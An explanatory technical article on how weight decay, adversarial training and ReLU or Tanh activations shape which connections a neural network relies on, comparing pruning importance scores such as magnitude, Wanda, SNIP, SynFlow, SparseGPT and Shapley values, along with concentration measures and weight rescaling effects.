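# How adversarial training, weight decay and the activation function change which connections a neural network relies on

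## Connections, training choices and what reliance means

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output, such as a score for each label the image might have. It consists of simple units, called neurons, and the connections between them. Each connection takes a number from one neuron, multiplies it by a weight and passes the result to another neuron. During training, an algorithm starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples.

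Engineers can often delete a large share of a trained network's connections without much harm. Which connections matter, and how many, depends partly on whether the weights are steadily shrunk during training (weight decay), whether the network is trained on inputs altered to cause mistakes (adversarial training), and which activation function the neurons apply. There are few direct measurements of these effects, and most come from small image classifiers.

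### One neuron and its activation function

Suppose that n connections lead into a neuron and bring it the values x₁ to xₙ. The neuron multiplies each value by the weight of its connection, adds the products and adds a constant of its own, the bias b:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The neuron then applies an activation function to z and sends the result along its outgoing connections. In a feedforward network, the neurons are arranged in layers, and values travel only from the input layer through the hidden layers to the output layer. Such a network can be drawn as a graph, with neurons as nodes and connections as edges. In convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, the same weight is used at many positions in the image, so it corresponds to many edges.

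Without an activation function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. The two functions that matter here are

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Tanh(z) = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ) / (eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ)

ReLU leaves positive values as they are and turns negative ones into zero, while Tanh squeezes every value smoothly into the range from −1 to 1. At z = −5, for example, ReLU gives 0 and Tanh gives −0.9999. Both curves are flat or almost flat at that point (the slope is zero for ReLU and about 0.0002 for Tanh), so a small change in any incoming value or weight makes practically no difference to the neuron's output. The two functions differ in how they affect the outgoing connections. An inactive ReLU neuron sends zero, so its outgoing connections contribute nothing for that input, however large their weights, whereas a saturated Tanh neuron sends almost −1, so its outgoing connections still contribute.

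*Post-Training Neural Network Pruning using Graph Curvature* (Tan, Sia and colleagues, 2026) uses this asymmetry in a method for ranking connections. The method discounts a connection in a ReLU network when the neuron at either end is inactive, but in a Tanh network only when the receiving neuron is saturated.

### Weight decay

During training a loss function measures how badly the outputs fit the examples, and the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Plain gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its gradient. Weight decay also shrinks the weight at each step:

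w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is the weight, L the loss on the current batch of examples, η the learning rate (the size of the step) and λ the strength of the decay. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical λ for language models. With a learning rate of 0.001, decay then removes one ten-thousandth of the weight at each step. A weight keeps its size only if updates from the examples offset this decay, and without those updates it loses half its size in about 6,900 steps.

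Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, trace the rule to Hanson and Pratt (1988), who wrote the shrinking factor as 1 − λ, without the learning rate. For plain gradient descent, the rule has the same effect as L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Because the weights are squared, large ones account for a disproportionate share of the penalty, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021).

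The two methods differ under Adam, a widely used optimiser that scales each weight's step according to the past size of its gradients. Adam also rescales the gradient of the penalty, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the others. The variant AdamW applies the shrinking separately, at the same rate for all weights. Loshchilov and Hutter note that software libraries often label the penalty "weight decay" as well. The distinction matters for the study of connections because the weights that the two methods treat differently are those to which the loss has been most sensitive, and the network may well depend on some of them.

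### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that the network misclassifies it. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes adversarial images that look the same as the originals to a person but cause far more errors than random noise, even much larger noise. Researchers write the limit as ε. In the most common version, no pixel may change by more than ε, often measured on the 0 to 255 scale that computers use to store brightness.

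Adversarial training makes the network practise on such inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it as one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum, over all changes δ within ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is all the weights and biases, x is an input and y is its correct label. The inner part searches for the change to x that raises the loss most, and the outer part searches for values of θ that keep the loss low even under that change.

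Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of realistic size. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and move every input value by a small amount α in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. Bring any value that now lies more than ε from its original back to the limit, then return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

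With ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel whose original value is 100 might start at 103. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the pixel moves to 105, 107 and then 109, and step 3 returns it to 108. The training algorithm then updates the weights as usual, using the loss on the altered image. This update treats the alteration as fixed, although different weights would lead to a different alteration. A classical theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions. ReLU networks do not meet its conditions, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

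Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and limit. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, against seven-step PGD with ε = 8. It correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images, 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps. The gap between attacks was much wider for a network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on one-step attacks. At ε = 8, its accuracy was 74.5% against attacks of that kind but 3.0% against an iterative version of the same attack. A robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack may lower.

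### What it means to rely on a connection

A network relies on a connection to the extent that changing the connection, or removing it by setting its weight to zero, changes the network's behavior. "Behavior" needs a definition in each case because it may mean the exact output on one image or the accuracy over a whole test set, and the output can change a good deal before the accuracy changes at all.

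Many of a neural network's connections can be removed without hurting its accuracy, which raises the question of which ones it relies on. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) trained image classifiers, deleted the connections with the smallest weights, retrained the rest and repeated the cycle. They cut AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, and its error rate went from 42.78% to 42.77%. They cut VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million, also with no increase in error. In AlexNet, the first layer kept 84% of its weights, while the two largest layers kept 9% each.

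Much of this pruning depended on retraining, however. Without it, Han and colleagues could remove only about half of AlexNet's connections with no loss of accuracy, and accuracy began to fall when about a third were left. Pruning with retraining shows how small a network can be and still do the task, since the surviving weights adjust to make up for the removed ones. To learn which connections the trained network relied on, one has to delete some and leave the rest unchanged.

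Tan and colleagues did so with small image classifiers and concluded that standard models "do not utilize the vast majority of the available weights". This conclusion is slightly stronger than the test supports, because a connection that duplicates the work of others can also be removed without loss, even though the network was using it.

Large language models withstand less pruning. In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report that pruning in a single pass, without retraining, works tolerably until 50 or 60% of the weights are removed, after which performance drops sharply. They removed 70% of the roughly seven billion weights in LLaMA-2-7B. Average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.2% to 49.2% with their method, which prunes in stages and adapts the model in between, and to 33.6% when they simply removed the smallest weights. The finding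 that most connections can be removed with little loss therefore applies to many networks, especially image classifiers, but not to all.

### Concentrated and spread reliance

Two toy networks illustrate the distinction. Each has one input x, ten hidden ReLU neurons and one output neuron that adds up what it receives. Every hidden neuron has an incoming weight of 1 and a bias of 0, so at x = 1 each outputs 1. The networks differ only in the weights of the ten connections to the output neuron. In the concentrated network, one of these weights is 1 and the other nine are 0. In the spread network, all ten are 0.1.

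Both networks give the same output for every possible input, and no test of accuracy could tell them apart. Deleting connections can:

| Connections to the output that are deleted | Concentrated network, output at x = 1 | Spread network, output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| the strongest one | 0 | 0.9 |
| the five weakest | 1 | 0.5 |
| the nine weakest | 1 | 0.1 |

Reliance is concentrated when a few connections hold most of the importance, and spread when many hold similar shares. The concentrated network still works without nine of its ten connections, but fails completely if the tenth is deleted. Each deletion in the spread network removes some of the output, but at most a tenth of the original amount. Accuracy may not reflect this gradual loss. If the label depends only on whether the output exceeds 0.5, the spread network still gives the right answer at x = 1 after four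 deletions.

Some real networks depend heavily on a few individual weights. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set to zero a few weights that earlier research had singled out in five language models. In OLMo-1B, which has 1.28 billion weights, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) rose by a factor of 3,663, and accuracy on a four-choice science test dropped from 60.7% to 27.0%, barely above guessing. In five other models, zeroing weights chosen for their large size had no measurable effect. Those models may still have critical weights that selecting by size missed, but the result shows that a large weight is not necessarily an important connection, which is why researchers have devised other scores of importance.

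Whether reliance is concentrated or spread could affect how robust a network is to damage and to altered inputs. Damage occurs, for instance, when engineers prune the network or store its weights with fewer digits. The toy example suggests that the concentrated network would survive the loss of most single connections but fail if it lost the one it relies on. The arrangement makes no difference to altered inputs in the toy example, because the two networks compute the same function and so have exactly the same adversarial examples and robust accuracy. If spread reliance goes together with resistance to adversarial examples in real networks, the cause must lie in how training changes the function as a whole, and the arrangement of the connections may be only a side effect.

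A network's output can be easier to explain when only a few connections are important. An investigator has one path to trace in the concentrated network but ten in the spread network, and also has to notice that all ten do the same job. But a large network performs many tasks with the same weights. If a few connections account for most of its behaviour, each may serve several purposes at once, and a short list of important connections could be harder to interpret than a long one.

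## Scoring the importance of a single connection

The most direct score for a connection j is the rise in loss that comes from deleting it:

ΔLⱼ = L(network without j) − L(full network)

where L is the average loss over a fixed set of examples. Le Cun, Denker and Solla used this definition in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), an early paper on pruning, but considered it far too laborious to compute directly. A network with m connections needs m + 1 passes over the examples, as Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) point out in *SNIP*. With five million connections and one second per pass, that takes 58 days.

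Researchers therefore estimate importance with scores that are faster to compute. On one small image classifier, Tan and colleagues needed 0.01 seconds to compute weight magnitude, 0.27 for the gradient score SNIP, 21 for SynFlow, 66 for SparseGPT, and about 1,060 seconds per example for neural curvature, their own graph-based score. A slower score does not necessarily rank connections better, because each score leaves out something different.

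### Weight magnitude

The cheapest score is the size of the weight:

s = |w|

Scoring a connection by the size of its weight needs no data and almost no computation, but it ignores the input the connection receives. Suppose a neuron has two incoming connections. One has a weight of 3 and receives an input near 0.01, so it contributes about 0.03 to the neuron's sum. The other has a weight of 0.5 and receives an input of 4, so it contributes 2. A method that deletes the smaller weight would remove the second connection, which supplies nearly all of the sum.

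Inputs of such different sizes occur in practice. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research showing that, in language models with about six billion parameters or more, a few internal values are about 100 times larger than the rest. Setting those values to zero makes the models predict text much worse.

Magnitudes are also hard to compare between layers. Lee and colleagues note that normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through a network, affect the size of the weights. In a ReLU network, enlarging the weights into a neuron and shrinking those out of it can leave the output unchanged.

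### Activation times weight

For a single input, the obvious remedy is to multiply the weight by the value that arrives, |w · x|. Sun and colleagues extend this to a whole calibration set, the few examples on which one computes a data-dependent score. Their method, Wanda, uses

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight from input j to neuron i, and ‖Xⱼ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squares of input j over all the calibration data, which was 128 passages of text. In the example above, the scores for one input are 0.03 and 2, which puts the connections in the right order.

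However, the calculation stops at the receiving neuron, so a connection can have a high score but no effect on the output if that neuron is an inactive ReLU or its outgoing weights are all zero.

Wanda also ranks the incoming connections of each neuron separately and deletes the same share from every neuron. Sun and colleagues found that this worked better than ranking a whole layer together for language models, but not for image classifiers. Ranking by neuron is a sensible way to compress a model, but it is a poor way to study which connections the model relies on, because it deletes the same share whether a neuron needs nearly all of its connections or none.

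### Weight times gradient

To take the rest of the network into account, Lee and colleagues attach an imaginary gate c to each connection, so that its effective weight is c · w. The gate stands at 1 in the intact network, and setting it to 0 deletes the connection. The slope of the loss at c = 1 then serves as an estimate of what would happen over the whole way down to 0. By the chain rule this slope is the weight times its gradient, and SNIP takes the absolute value:

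s = |w · ∂L/∂w|

One forward and one backward pass give every connection's score. Lee and colleagues divide each score by the sum of all the scores, which leaves their ranking unchanged. They designed SNIP to prune a network before training, but others apply it to trained networks. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022), for example, uses it to find circuits in image networks, partly because it does not depend on retraining.

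The slope at one point can poorly predict the effect of a large change. For example, a Tanh neuron with zero bias and a single connection that contributes 5 has an output of 0.9999, and the slope of Tanh there is about 0.00018. Multiplying the slope by the contribution gives an estimate that deleting the connection will change the output by 5 × 0.00018, or about 0.0009. The output actually falls from 0.9999 to 0, a change more than a thousand times larger.

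Gradients also shrink as training succeeds. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020), in *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning*, give the extreme case of a network of four ReLU neurons that computes the larger of two positive numbers exactly. Its error is zero for every input, so its gradients are zero too. All four neurons therefore look useless by gradient scores, although three of them are necessary.

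Scores also differ in whether they keep the sign of a connection's effect. SNIP averages the loss over the examples before it takes the absolute value, so a connection that helps on half of them and hurts equally on the other half scores zero. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) scores a language model's individual weights in two ways. It keeps the sign of the estimated effect to find weights whose deletion would make certain responses less likely, and uses only the size of the effect to protect weights that other responses depend on, since a change in either direction would be unwelcome. The sign can also matter for accuracy. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) cites work in which deleting individual attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, improved a language model's reasoning.

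### Rankings across layers, layer collapse and SynFlow

A score can rank connections correctly within each layer but not across the whole network. The usual symptom is layer collapse, in which pruning removes every connection in one layer and cuts the network in two, even though many connections remain in other layers.

Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, trace the problem to a conservation law. In a ReLU network without biases, increasing all the weights of any single layer by 1% increases the output by 1%. The products w · ∂L/∂w therefore add up to the same total in every layer. A larger layer divides this total among more connections, so its average score is lower. The law is exact for signed products in networks with ReLU-like activations, but it does not cover Tanh. SNIP's absolute values closely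 followed the same pattern in an image network that Tanaka and colleagues examined.

Suppose one layer has 100 connections and another has 10,000, and that within each layer all connections score equally and the scores add up to 1. Each connection then scores 0.01 in the small layer and 0.0001 in the large one. Ranking both layers in a single list puts all 10,000 connections of the large layer at the bottom. Removing them leaves 100 connections, but no signal can get through the network.

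The individual scores may still be correct. Deleting one connection out of 10,000 may well do little harm, but each deletion does more harm as the layer empties, and scores computed once on the intact network do not reflect this. Recomputing the scores after each small round of deletions helps, because the same total score is then divided among fewer connections in a thinned layer, so each of them ranks higher.

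Deleting the connections with the smallest weights can also empty a whole layer. With very small training steps and no weight decay, gradient descent changes the sum of the squared weights by the same amount in every layer of a simple network. Large layers therefore tend to end up with smaller weights on average, and to be emptied first. Tanaka and colleagues saw the average weight sizes approach this pattern in a trained image classifier. Random deletion instead empties the smallest layer first.

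The evidence on whether SNIP avoids layer collapse is mixed. Tanaka and colleagues found that it caused collapse in untrained networks, and that recomputing the scores delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Tan and colleagues, who worked with small trained classifiers, say that SNIP can avoid it. Counting the surviving connections in each layer is therefore safer than assuming that a particular score prevents collapse.

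Tanaka and colleagues designed SynFlow to rule out layer collapse. For a simple network, the score of a connection is

s = (strength of all paths leading to it) × |w| × (strength of all paths leading from it to the output)

The strength of a path is the product of the absolute weights along it, and the strengths of parallel paths add up. If the paths into a connection add up to 4, its weight is 0.5 and the paths out of it add up to 3, it scores 4 × 0.5 × 3 = 6. All scores are positive and every layer has the same total, so a round cannot empty a layer if the connections it deletes have a combined score below that total. The method usually takes 100 rounds, so keeping 1% of a network means deleting about 4.5% of the remaining connections in each round.

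In tests on twelve combinations of image network and dataset, SynFlow did better than magnitude, SNIP and random deletion once fewer than about 3% of the connections remained. Tanaka and colleagues pruned these networks before training, so the result shows which connections are worth training, which may differ from those a trained network uses. SynFlow's main weakness as a measure of reliance is that it uses no data. It treats every input as 1, so it has the same problem as weight magnitude in the example with inputs of 0.01 and 4. It also uses absolute values, so it scores two paths that cancel each other as twice as strong as one path.

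### Second-order estimates

Where SNIP extends a straight line from the current weight to zero, a second-order estimate also allows for curvature:

ΔLⱼ ≈ −wⱼgⱼ + ½Hⱼⱼwⱼ²

Here g is the gradient and Hⱼⱼ is the second derivative of the loss, or how fast the slope changes as the weight changes. Optimal brain damage, the method of Le Cun and colleagues, assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the gradient is zero, and scores each connection by the remaining term, ½Hⱼⱼwⱼ². This score can therefore be positive for an important connection whose gradient score is zero. For example, in the network that picks the larger of two numbers, the loss is flat at the current weights but rises on either side.

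This formula treats each weight as if the others had no influence on the effect of deleting it. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, report that optimal brain damage, like magnitude, often removes the wrong weights. Their alternative, optimal brain surgeon, uses the whole table H of second derivatives and scores a connection by

s = wⱼ² / (2[H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ)

This score estimates how much the loss would rise if a connection were deleted and the other weights were adjusted to compensate as well as possible. This matters when studying reliance because a connection that the network uses heavily can receive a low score if other connections could replace it.

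For five million connections, the table H has 25 trillion entries. Frantar and Alistarh avoid it in *SparseGPT* (2023) by working on one layer at a time and trying only to keep that layer's output close to the original on a calibration set. The score becomes

Sᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ² / [(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

where X holds the layer's inputs and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable (it has nothing to do with weight decay). SparseGPT removed 50 to 60% of the weights from two language models with about 175 billion parameters each, with little loss and in under 4.5 hours. Sun and colleagues show that if one ignores the overlap between different inputs and sets λ to zero, the score reduces to the square of Wanda's, which gives the same ranking.

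To run quickly, SparseGPT tries to preserve the output of each layer, including any part that later layers hardly use. It also adjusts the remaining weights as it deletes others, so its results, like those of pruning with retraining, are only indirect evidence of which connections the original model relied on.

### Direct removal and redundant connections

Deleting a connection and rerunning the network avoids all these approximations and takes little compute for a few dozen candidates. However, it can understate a connection's importance when other connections do the same job.

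Suppose two duplicate connections each contribute 1 to a unit that needs a total of at least 0.5 to work. Deleting either one leaves 1, so the unit still works and both connections get a score of zero. Deleting both leaves 0, and the unit fails. Ranking connections by these scores would put both among the least important in the network, so pruning the lowest-ranked connections would remove them both.

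Scores that approximate single removals have the same weakness. If two connections are duplicates, SparseGPT's score is close to zero for each, because doubling the weight of one would make up for removing the other. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* computes all its scores on the intact model and then deletes the chosen weights together. This is a common shortcut, but it can miss such interactions.

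*Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (Adamczewski, Li and van Gool, 2024) illustrates a milder case with a layer of three nodes. Accuracy is 90% with all three nodes and 10% with none. Removing node 1 from the complete layer lowers accuracy by only 5 percentage points, but adding it to the empty layer raises accuracy by 45, so neither figure alone is a fair measure of the node's contribution.

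### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages over all such situations. Imagine adding the parts of a network one by one in some order and noting how much performance rises when part i joins. Its Shapley value is the average rise over every possible order:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [ v(parts before i, plus i) − v(parts before i) ]

Here v is the performance, such as accuracy, of the network with only those parts in place. Direct removal measures part i's contribution only in the orders where it comes last. In the three-node example, node 1 raises accuracy by 45, 45, 15, 35, 5 and 5 points in the six orders, so its Shapley value is 25. The values of all the parts add up to the difference in performance between the full network and the empty one, so each value can be read as that part's share of the difference.

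For the two duplicates, whichever joins first makes the unit work and the other adds nothing, so each gets half the credit. But an equal split does not always mean redundancy. If the unit needed 1.5 instead of 0.5, both connections would be indispensable, and the Shapley values would be the same:

| | Unit needs 0.5 | Unit needs 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of deleting one connection | none | unit fails |
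| Effect of deleting both | unit fails | unit fails |
| Shapley value of each (working unit = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

To tell a spare connection from an essential partner, one still has to delete them singly and together.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs one evaluation for every subset of parts, or 2ⁿ for n parts, and Ancona and colleagues put the practical limit at 15 to 20 parts. Researchers therefore average over a random sample of orders. With five samples and 100 images, Ancona and colleagues scored all the neurons or channels (groups of neurons that share weights) in one layer of a 15-million-parameter image network in 4 to 22 seconds. Stier, Gianini and colleagues (2018) found in *Analysing Neural Network Topologies* that they needed at least 100 samples. Scoring 15 million connections separately would take 75 million evaluations even with five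 samples each.

For this reason, most published work applies Shapley values to neurons or channels, although Adamczewski and colleagues also allow for single weights in fully connected layers. Stier and colleagues report that Shapley values identified dispensable neurons better than the size of their weights did. Ancona and colleagues found that Shapley values outperformed several other scores when there was too little data for retraining. Neither result shows that sampled Shapley values are accurate enough to rank individual connections, whose contributions are much smaller.

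### Which scores agree with removal

Researchers usually compare importance scores by deleting many connections together, starting with the lowest-scoring, and measuring how well the network still performs. This tests whether the network can do without the lowest-scoring connections as a group, which is slightly different from testing whether a score correctly ranks the effects of removing each connection alone.

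In language models, scores that take the inputs into account do clearly better than magnitude. Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights in the linear layers of several models, without retraining, and measured average accuracy (%) on seven tasks:

| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 60.0 | 46.9 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| LLaMA-65B | 67.0 | 62.7 | 66.7 | 66.3 |

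The three rankings can still be very similar. *All-in-One* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between magnitude and the other two scores in one layer each of two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. If the same holds for the older models in the table, the accuracy lost under magnitude pruning comes from a small minority of weights that magnitude ranks wrongly. In that case, a high correlation between two scores is weak evidence that one can replace the other.

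Image classifiers do not follow the same pattern. Tan and colleagues found that magnitude did better than SNIP, SynFlow and SparseGPT on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. *ExPLAIND* (2025) tests a different score, which estimates how much each parameter influences an image classifier's predictions. When this score was used to delete 70 to 99% of the weights without retraining, the network's outputs stayed closer to the original ones than after magnitude pruning with retraining. This supports the score, but the comparison somewhat favours it because retraining itself changes a network's outputs.

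A network can also keep its general performance while losing a particular ability. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, studied GPT-2, an early language model, on a task that requires choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence. Earlier research had identified 26 attention heads that perform this task. Deleting half or more of all heads by magnitude removed some of these 26, and accuracy fell almost to chance. When Faumi instead deleted 30% of the neurons by magnitude, all 26 heads remained, but some of their contributions changed sign and the model chose the right name only 17.7% of the time. Its perplexity was still better (74.6) than after random deletion of heads (140.1).

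These experiments concern whole heads and neurons, or large groups of weights. The best evidence so far on individual weights is the work of Subramanian and colleagues on critical weights. It is evidence against using magnitude to score importance, but it does not establish which of the other scores best approximates the effect of removing a weight directly.

### Choosing a score

The right score depends on the question:

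| Question | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Does the network need this particular connection? | Direct removal, alone and together with likely duplicates |
| What does a neuron receive from each connection on a given input? | Activation times weight, with its sign |
| Which of millions of connections deserve a closer look? | Weight times gradient, with absolute values taken for each example before averaging; then direct removal of the top candidates and a random sample of the rest |
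| How far can one compress a language model without retraining? | Wanda or SparseGPT |
| How do a few dozen neurons or channels share the work? | Sampled Shapley values |
| How many connections can go before accuracy falls? | Several scores, each recomputed as pruning proceeds |

Magnitude and random deletion are both worth including as baselines. Magnitude takes almost no computation to score, and a score that does no better than random deletion has not identified which connections matter. SynFlow is most useful as a check on layer collapse. If accuracy drops suddenly when pruning by another score but not by SynFlow, the other score may have led to the removal of every connection in a layer.

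The gradient score needs extra caution in Tanh networks, because important connections can score low when neurons are saturated. Directly removing a random sample of connections, including some with very low scores, would show how often this happens.

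## Comparing networks that were trained differently

Researchers can compare two networks by scoring the connections in each and calculating how unequal each network's scores are. They can also delete connections in order of score and record how accuracy falls. Both methods can mislead when the networks were trained differently, because training can change the size of the weights, and with it the quality of the scores, without changing which connections the network relies on.

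### Measures of concentration

Dividing each connection's score by the sum of all the scores gives that connection's share of the total importance. This works only when no score is negative, so it can be used with weight magnitude but not with neural curvature.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, takes the N shares in order from the smallest, p₁, to the largest:

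G = 1 − 2 · Σₖ pₖ · (N − k + ½) / N

G is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when one connection out of very many has a share of 1. If five connections have shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, the sum is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.27, so G is 1 − 2 × 0.27 = 0.46.

The effective number of connections is

N_eff = 1 / Σₖ pₖ²

If n connections have equal shares and the rest have none, the effective number is n. In the example, the squares add up to 0.355, so the effective number for the five connections is about 2.8.

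| Shares | Gini coefficient | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.46 | 2.8 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 and five zeros | 0.73 | 2.8 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.42 | 3.0 |

The last two rows show that the measures can disagree. The network whose top share is 0.6 is more concentrated than the other by effective number, but less concentrated by Gini coefficient. The effective number depends mostly on the largest shares, while the Gini coefficient also reflects how small the smallest ones are.

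*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) tested fifteen sparsity measures against six requirements, and only the Gini coefficient met them all. Two of the requirements are that adding zeros to a list should make it count as more concentrated, and that duplicating the whole list should change nothing. The effective number fails both, since it ignores added zeros and doubles when the list is duplicated. That is reasonable for a measure of how many connections matter, but the two measures can disagree when networks differ in size. A wide network with many unused connections has a high Gini coefficient even if it relies on the same number of connections as a narrow one.

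A Gini coefficient is hard to interpret without a baseline. The magnitudes of weights drawn at random from a normal distribution, as in many untrained networks, already have a Gini coefficient of 0.41. The coefficient also depends on which score is used. Squaring the scores in the example raises it from 0.46 to 0.66 without changing the order of the connections. SparseGPT's score is roughly the square of Wanda's, so a higher coefficient under SparseGPT would not show that reliance is more concentrated.

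The pruning curve avoids this problem because it depends only on how the scores rank the connections. It plots accuracy against the fraction of connections removed, starting with the lowest-scoring. Tan and colleagues compute the ranking on a few validation images and measure accuracy on separate test images, without retraining. One can summarise a curve by the fraction removed when accuracy has fallen by a set amount. For one CIFAR-10 classifier pruned by magnitude, Tan and colleagues set this amount at 0.025 and reached it after removing 43.6% of the weights. This percentage is a lower limit on how much of the network can be removed for that loss of accuracy, because a better ranking might allow more deletions.

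### The rescaling trap

For any positive number λ, ReLU(λz) = λ · ReLU(z). Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by λ therefore multiplies its output by λ, and dividing its outgoing weights by λ cancels the change. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) gives this rule for feedforward ReLU networks in general. Consider a neuron with a bias of 0, one incoming weight and one outgoing weight, an input of 1, and λ = 10:

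| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weight | 0.2 | 2 |
| Outgoing weight | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Output | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Slope of the output with respect to the incoming weight | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Incoming weight × slope | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Slope of the output with respect to the outgoing weight | 0.2 | 2 |
| Outgoing weight × slope | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The function is the same, but judged by magnitude, the incoming connection is now the more important of the two, where before it was the less important. Weight times gradient has not changed for either connection, because each gradient was divided by the same factor that its weight was multiplied by.

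Rescaling can also distort measures of concentration that are based on weight magnitude. The spread toy network described earlier has ten incoming weights of 1 and ten outgoing weights of 0.1, so its effective number of connections by magnitude is 12.0. Rescaling every neuron so that all the weights are 0.316 raises this number to 20. Multiplying a single neuron's incoming weight by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weight by 1,000 lowers it to about 1. All these versions compute the same function, and the effective number measured by weight times gradient is 20 for each of them.

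Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, tested how much rescaling a network's weights can reduce its accuracy after pruning. They trained ResNet18, an image classifier with about 12 million weights, on the large photo collection ImageNet. For each channel, they randomly chose 1, 128 or 4,096, multiplied the incoming weights by that number and divided the outgoing weights by it. They then pruned the network, reset the surviving weights to their values early in training and retrained. The table gives the final accuracy (%); the unpruned network reached 67.7%.

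| Weights removed | Magnitude, no rescaling | Magnitude, after rescaling | Path-magnitude, with or without rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69.0 | 68.7 | 68.8 |
| 40% | 68.8 | 63.1 | 68.6 |
| 60% | 68.2 | 57.5 | 67.9 |
| 80% | 66.5 | 15.8 | 66.0 |

Path-magnitude, the paper's own score, equals the SynFlow score in a simple network without biases. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce rescaling factors as extreme as 4,096, and without rescaling, magnitude did slightly better than path-magnitude. The experiment therefore shows that magnitude can fail badly, but not that it usually does.

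Comparisons of training recipes have a milder form of the same problem. Liu, Cui and Chan (2020) point out in *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks* that rescaling changes the weight-decay penalty but not the network's function, so weight decay favours some versions of a network over others that compute the same function. Networks trained with and without weight decay may therefore have different weight magnitudes even if they rely on their connections in the same way.

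Several other scores avoid this problem. Deleting a connection has the same effect in every rescaled version of the network. Gonon and colleagues prove that the optimal brain damage score does not change either, although it can if the second derivatives are estimated with a common shortcut. Wanda's scores do change, but its ranking stays the same because it compares only connections into the same neuron, whose scores all change by the same factor.

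Scores for whole neurons need the same care. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) points out that rescaling can arbitrarily reorder neurons ranked by output variance. Multiplying each neuron's variance by the sum of its squared outgoing weights removes the problem.

### Tanh and batch normalisation

Tanh networks cannot be rescaled in this way, since Tanh(10z) is not 10 · Tanh(z). But because Tanh(−z) = −Tanh(z), flipping the sign of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. As in any network, reordering the neurons in a layer, with their weights, also leaves the function unchanged.

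Sussmann proved in 1992 that flipping signs and reordering neurons are the only ways to change the parameters of a tanh network with one hidden layer without changing its function, unless some neurons are redundant (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023, *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*). Fefferman later proved a similar result for deep networks that meet certain conditions, according to *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019). Neither change affects the set of weight magnitudes, so the function of such a network determines how concentrated its magnitudes are.

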